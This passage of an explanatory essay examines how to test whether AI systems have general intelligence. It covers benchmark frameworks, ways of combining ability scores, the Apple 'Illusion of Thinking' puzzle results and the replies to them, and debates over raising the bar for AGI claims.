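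A follower of Searle would add that a helix of numbers is still only symbols arranged by form, so finding a mechanism could never prove understanding in his sense. Internal evidence is more useful for ruling out that a model works like Block's lookup-table machine. The angle method found in the small clock model shows that the model doesn't look up those sums in a table, though not that its processing has the "richness" Block required.

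### Which wrong passes can internal evidence rule out?

Internal evidence can already rule out simple recall on some small, well-defined tasks. Researchers have to find a method inside the model that covers cases missing from the training data, and then intervene on the model's internals to show that it uses that method.

A rougher check is available for larger models. In a study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered only for a few specific inputs. The model then did much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given. If a model's score on a reasoning test fell sharply after the same kind of removal, the tester would have good reason to suspect that the model had memorized the answers.

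Intervention can also test whether a model relies on a particular shortcut. Suppressing the model's internal response to the shortcut leaves the question unchanged, whereas altering the question may make it harder. The suppression might also damage other abilities, so the tester should make a similar change elsewhere in the network and compare the two scores. This method works only for shortcuts that someone has already thought of and can locate.

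None of these checks can stop a tester from mistaking a narrow ability for a general one. The small clock model has a real method for adding, which researchers understand in detail, but the model can do nothing else.

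## How should many results be combined, and when do strict tests fail capable systems?

The small clock model would pass any test made up of sums on its own clock, and a tester would notice how narrow it is only after asking it to do something else. Testing for breadth takes many tasks, whose results must then be combined. An average can hide the complete lack of an ability, while a rule that requires success at every task would fail most people. Reporting a separate score for each ability, alongside the scores of people who did the same tasks, avoids both problems better than any single number.

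### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and finding which abilities go together. Almost all major IQ tests now follow this theory. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.

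| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
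| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

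In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better in a suitable harness, especially on memory.

The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can write new questions that no model has memorised. Anyone can mark the answers, which means the test again relies on human judges. But judges have less room to credit a system with abilities it lacks when they only have to decide whether it remembered an address than when they have to decide whether it is intelligent.

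The weights are harder to defend. A natural-sounding voice is worth 3 points, while planning and adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback) are worth 1 point each. Chollet would put adaptation close to the centre of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that the psychological theory gives the list a stable basis, but points out that the researchers still chose the weights and the rule for adding them up. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable. They also say that a score of 100 means mastery of every tested ability, so many college graduates would fall short of it.

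### How an average hides a zero

Suppose three systems have these percentage scores for ten equally weighted abilities:

| Way of combining | 90 in all ten | 100 in nine, 10 in one | 100 in nine, 0 in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 90 | 79 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 90 | 53 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary average doesn't distinguish the first system from the last. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a total score can hide a serious weakness. In their example, a system scores 90 overall but can't store any new memories. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities along with the total.

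Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the formula instead:

combined score = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here each *s* is the score for one ability, *n* is the number of abilities, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when *p* is 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. An earlier version of GPT-5's scores gives an ordinary average of 58 per cent, a geometric mean of 16 per cent and a harmonic mean of 0. Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

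GPT-5's 16 per cent isn't really a measurement, because it depends on how Fourati handled zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaced each zero with about a millionth of full marks. With a thousandth, GPT-5 would have scored about 31 per cent, and with a billionth, about 8 per cent.

A zero also doesn't always matter as much as these formulas imply. A deaf person would score zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could form hardly any new lasting memories, but he still scored above average on an IQ test. He needed care for the rest of his life, so Fourati is right that a gap like this can be disabling. But the formula doesn't measure whether the person's or system's remaining abilities are broad enough to count as general.

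### Comparing each ability with people's

The framework in Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) has no total score. It lists ten "faculties", eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. The framework measures speed separately.

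Testers would give a system several private tasks for each faculty, in different formats, because an odd format can raise or lower a score. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults the system outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

So far the framework is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles for three imaginary systems and say that existing tests have large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

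They also say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lagging behind" means scoring below the median person, most people would fail too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A fairer rule would allow a system as many weak faculties as capable people typically have, as long as they are no weaker than those people's.

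The two frameworks also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of earlier work each time it starts. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools. They admit that history questions no longer test what a system remembers if it has web access.

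Testing the whole system makes more sense for a claim about ability, provided the tester reports which harness the system used. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rereading will fail on work that builds up over days or weeks, which testers can check by setting such work.

### A sum over every possible environment

A list of human abilities may suit a nonhuman system badly. Shane Legg, who later helped write the DeepMind framework, and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that doesn't mention people at all. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says that they surveyed about 70 informal definitions and summed them up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is:

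Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- *π* is the agent, the system under test, and *Υ* (upsilon) is its intelligence.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited.
- *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*. In a chess environment, for example, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
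- *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen "reference machine".
- *2^(−K)* is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit one has a weight of 1/1,024.

Nobody can calculate this sum, because it covers infinitely many environments, some of which never end, and because, as with Chollet's formula, no general method can find the shortest programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* therefore calls it a theoretical definition that isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. The practical version instead tests the agent on a random sample of programs, for a limited time on each.

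*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. First, the result depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes every *K* by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for very complex environments, but a 50-bit change in *K* changes a weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Second, the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. A 10-bit environment counts about 10²⁷ times as much as a 100-bit one, and a task like running a hospital would need a program far longer than 100 bits.

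The formula is useful because it makes breadth part of the definition of intelligence, but it doesn't remove the arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to. Unlike Chollet's formula, it also doesn't account for practice, so a system could get credit for the simplest environments by using stored responses, even if it couldn't handle anything unfamiliar.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

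In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, accepting whichever hypothesis would best account for the evidence, rather than using a formula. They say, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." Their starting point, as quoted by Daily Nous, is a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

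According to Johnson, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each one. Of their three tiers of evidence, they think current models have reached the first two, conversation and expert performance. Besides olympiad medals, the expert tier includes PhD-level problems in several fields and competent creative and practical reasoning. They don't require the third tier, revolutionary discoveries, because few people reach it. Nor do they require perfection, mastery of every subject, or a mind that works like a human's. They then answer a series of objections, including these:

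| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models have no internal model of the world | It is enough to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| Models have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone asked it a question, and could still count as intelligent |
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
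| Models make things up | People have false memories and often state them confidently |
| Models need far more examples than children do | A chess master who took ten years to reach a standard plays as well as one who took a year |

The answer about chess masters is right about chess ability, but a slow learner will still do badly at any unfamiliar task that allows little practice. The answer about false memories is incomplete. A commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge ends. This ability is metacognition, one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. A tester can measure it by asking a model how confident it is in each answer and comparing its confidence with its accuracy.

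The philosopher Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about bodies, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. They could avoid this by leaving physical skills out of the definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Will Conner, another commenter, thought Chen and colleagues dealt with goals too quickly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one field to another, and must form and pursue new goals when its situation changes. Carrying knowledge across fields is clearly part of general intelligence, but choosing one's own goals seems less essential, since a system that could do well at any task someone gave it would still have a very broad ability.

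*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and argues that the question itself is a bigger problem than their answer. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, reject the comparison with individual people. They argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, since even brilliant scientists depend on shared language, methods and institutions. This is a good reason not to compare a model with humanity as a whole, but a weaker reason to deny that the model has general intelligence, because no individual would match humanity either.

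### Are people and models comparable black boxes?

Vannacci objects that predicting tokens already explains what a language model does. He says Chen and colleagues wrongly treat both people and models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs. He argues that the two differ because our concept of intelligence comes from humans, and we don't fully know how the brain produces intelligence, whereas people designed and built language models and know their operating principle.

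The principle explains less than he suggests. The small clock model's developers knew exactly how they had trained it, but researchers still had to examine its internal workings to find out that it added numbers by combining angles. Testers need to know whether a model predicts tokens by looking up answers or by working them out, and they can't learn this just from knowing that it predicts tokens.

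The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection on Daily Nous. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour because intelligence is the best explanation, but says the inference must use everything we know, including how the behaviour came about. We can usually tell at a glance whether something in a shop is real fruit, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that many people were making convincing imitations. This is close to Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument, and it is a sound reason to ask for stronger evidence from a model than from a person.

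Maudlin goes further and says that output alone could never be enough, because a lookup table like Block's could produce the same output. He also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. Block's table shows only that intelligence doesn't follow logically from good answers. An inference to the best explanation doesn't need logical certainty, and a lookup table is a poor explanation of good answers when nobody could have stored them in advance.

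A model that mainly imitates should do well on tasks close to its training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones, while a general system should do reasonably well on both. Many of the achievements that Chen and colleagues list are in mathematics and science, where developers can give models a lot of specialised practice. Success at ordinary, varied work would therefore add more to their case than another medal in mathematics.

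### How much do many passes add?

How much evidence many tests provide together depends on whether they share a weakness. Suppose, as before, that one system in ten is general, and that 90 per cent of general systems and half of imitators pass a test. Passing one test raises the probability that a system is general from 10 per cent to about 17. If the tests' results are independent, passing ten raises it to about 98 per cent. If the same trick gets an imitator through all ten, passing ten raises the probability no further than passing one does.

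Requiring all ten passes would let through only about 0.1 per cent of imitators, but it would also reject about 65 per cent of the general systems, because each has ten chances to fail. Requiring at least eight passes out of ten would let through 93 per cent of general systems and about 5 per cent of imitators.

The tests also have to be sound, and the review of 445 benchmark articles by Bean and colleagues suggests that many are not. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), they started from 46,114 articles at six major venues for research on machine learning and language. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On 100 questions, chance could easily lead one model to score 85 per cent and an equally capable one to score 80. In addition, 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever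 items were easy to obtain.

Adding more tests reduces errors caused by chance. But it doesn't help if every test uses the same familiar material, as benchmarks built from public exam questions may.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Different tests of mathematics should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with one another more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a memory test ranked models in exactly the same order as a vocabulary test, it might not be measuring memory.

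Psychologists have studied these patterns in people for more than a century and found that those who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. They call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this work.

A common factor among models would need careful interpretation, though, because larger models tend to beat smaller ones at most things. Scores on different tests therefore rise together even if all the models lack the same ability. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' categories, yet both scored zero for storing new memories.

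### Competence and performance

A capable system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. English grammar allows "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but most people lose track halfway through. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. They know the grammar but can't hold enough of the unfinished sentence in memory.

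The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply this distinction to language models in their work on anthropocentric bias, the mistake of treating the human way of doing something as the standard. They describe two forms of the bias:

- *Overlooking obstacles.* A tester takes a failure as proof that the ability is missing, when something else about the test got in the way. For example, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found in 2023 that asking models which of two sentences is better can understate their knowledge of grammar. Comparing the probabilities the models give to the sentences is often more revealing.
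- *Dismissing unfamiliar methods.* A tester sees that a model solves a problem in an unhuman way and decides that the ability isn't genuine. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 would look wrong to a schoolteacher, but it is still addition.

These mistakes produce false negatives, just as over-attribution produces false positives. A tester can make both errors about the same model, by overestimating it because it converses well and then dismissing it because of a spelling mistake.

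The distinction can also become an excuse, because a model's defenders could blame every failure on some obstacle, and then no result would count against the model. Testers can check such an explanation by naming the obstacle, removing it and running the test again. The defenders were right if the model then succeeds, but if it still fails they need another explanation, and each additional explanation that fails makes it more likely that the ability is missing. Testers should check unfamiliar methods in a similar way before accepting them as a new kind of intelligence. The ConceptARC rule about colour code numbers gave the right answer, but it could fail if someone changed the numbers.

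### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. The researchers could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river-crossing puzzle, several pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

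On the easiest versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder versions, but beyond a certain size every model's score fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Many readers took the results as proof that the models' reasoning was fake.

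A reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* soon followed, by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes. It still raised serious points:

- *Some puzzles had no solution.* With a boat for three, six or more pairs can't cross under the rules. The models got no marks for failing to do something impossible.
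- *Some answers were too long.* The models had to write out every move, and some of them stopped and said that they were doing so to save space. The automatic marking couldn't tell this from not knowing what to do.
- *A shorter answer worked.* Models that couldn't list every move for 15 disks could write a short program that would produce the list.

Arithmetic shows how much answer length can explain. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose each move takes about ten tokens, and a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time. The models' limit was about 64,000 tokens.

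| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost none |

From 13 disks upwards, the full list of moves wouldn't fit within the output limit. The models were already failing at about ten disks or fewer, so the limit can't explain all the failures. Small slips explain some of the others, because the marking required a perfect list. A person copying out the 1,023 moves for ten disks might well make a mistake too, but the paper gave no human scores for comparison.

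Writing a program is better evidence that a model has a general method, much as Levesque's pamphlet is. But the program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model may have memorized it. A better test would be to change the rules, for example by forbidding moves between two of the pegs, and then ask the model for a program.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests with some of the obstacles removed. Given only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when asked for the moves in stages so that length mattered less. The river-crossing failures therefore came largely from the test, but the Tower of Hanoi failures came partly from the models.

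The reply didn't explain one result in Apple's data. Claude could complete the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of the river-crossing puzzle. This failure is better evidence of imitation than the failure on very tall stacks of disks, because the puzzle is solvable and its solution is short. However, the result comes from models from early 2025 and is weak evidence about later ones.

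### When is it fair to raise the bar?

Chen and colleagues accuse some sceptics of always responding to a success by predicting failure at the next thing. The psychologist Gary Marcus accuses the other side of lowering the standard. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he complains that OpenAI once described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" but reportedly went on to consider a definition based on $100 billion in profits, which he says the iPhone met long ago.

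If a pass wouldn't make someone more confident that a system is general, a failure can't make them less confident, and the reverse also holds. This follows from probability theory, because the probability before a test has to equal the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. In the earlier example, a pass raises the probability from 10 per cent to 17 and a failure lowers it to 2. Anyone who cited the first low scores on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence against general intelligence therefore has to count the later high scores as some evidence for it, unless they can point to something else that changed, such as practice on similar games.

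Making a test stricter is justified when someone has found a way to pass it without the ability it is meant to measure. Critics of the Winograd Schema Challenge, for example, identified sentences that a system could solve using word associations, and a tester could remove those sentences and run the test again. People with the ability should still be able to pass the new test. If critics add a requirement without finding any fault in the old test, they have only changed what is being tested. And if they can't describe any result that would satisfy them, as Vannacci can't for a computer whose mechanism is known, no test can settle the matter.

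It helps to write the standard down before the results come in, so that nobody can say it was invented after a success. Around 2023, Marcus and Ernest Davis listed tasks such as explaining the plot twists in a film, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. But very few people could do the last one, and a system without a body couldn't do the cooking, so a system could fail the list as a whole and still have general intelligence.

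The argument resumed after GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and Marcus replied that he had offered no evidence and no definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, agreed with Huang's conclusion and accused Marcus of demanding something closer to superintelligence. Forrester had published its own criteria in August 2025, so it can't be accused of adjusting them to fit Astra. But the first stage of its "AGI" requires a system to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision. The system must also, among other things, carry out related tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge, and use memory and self-criticism to refine what it does. A system could do all of this in one field and still be useless in every other.
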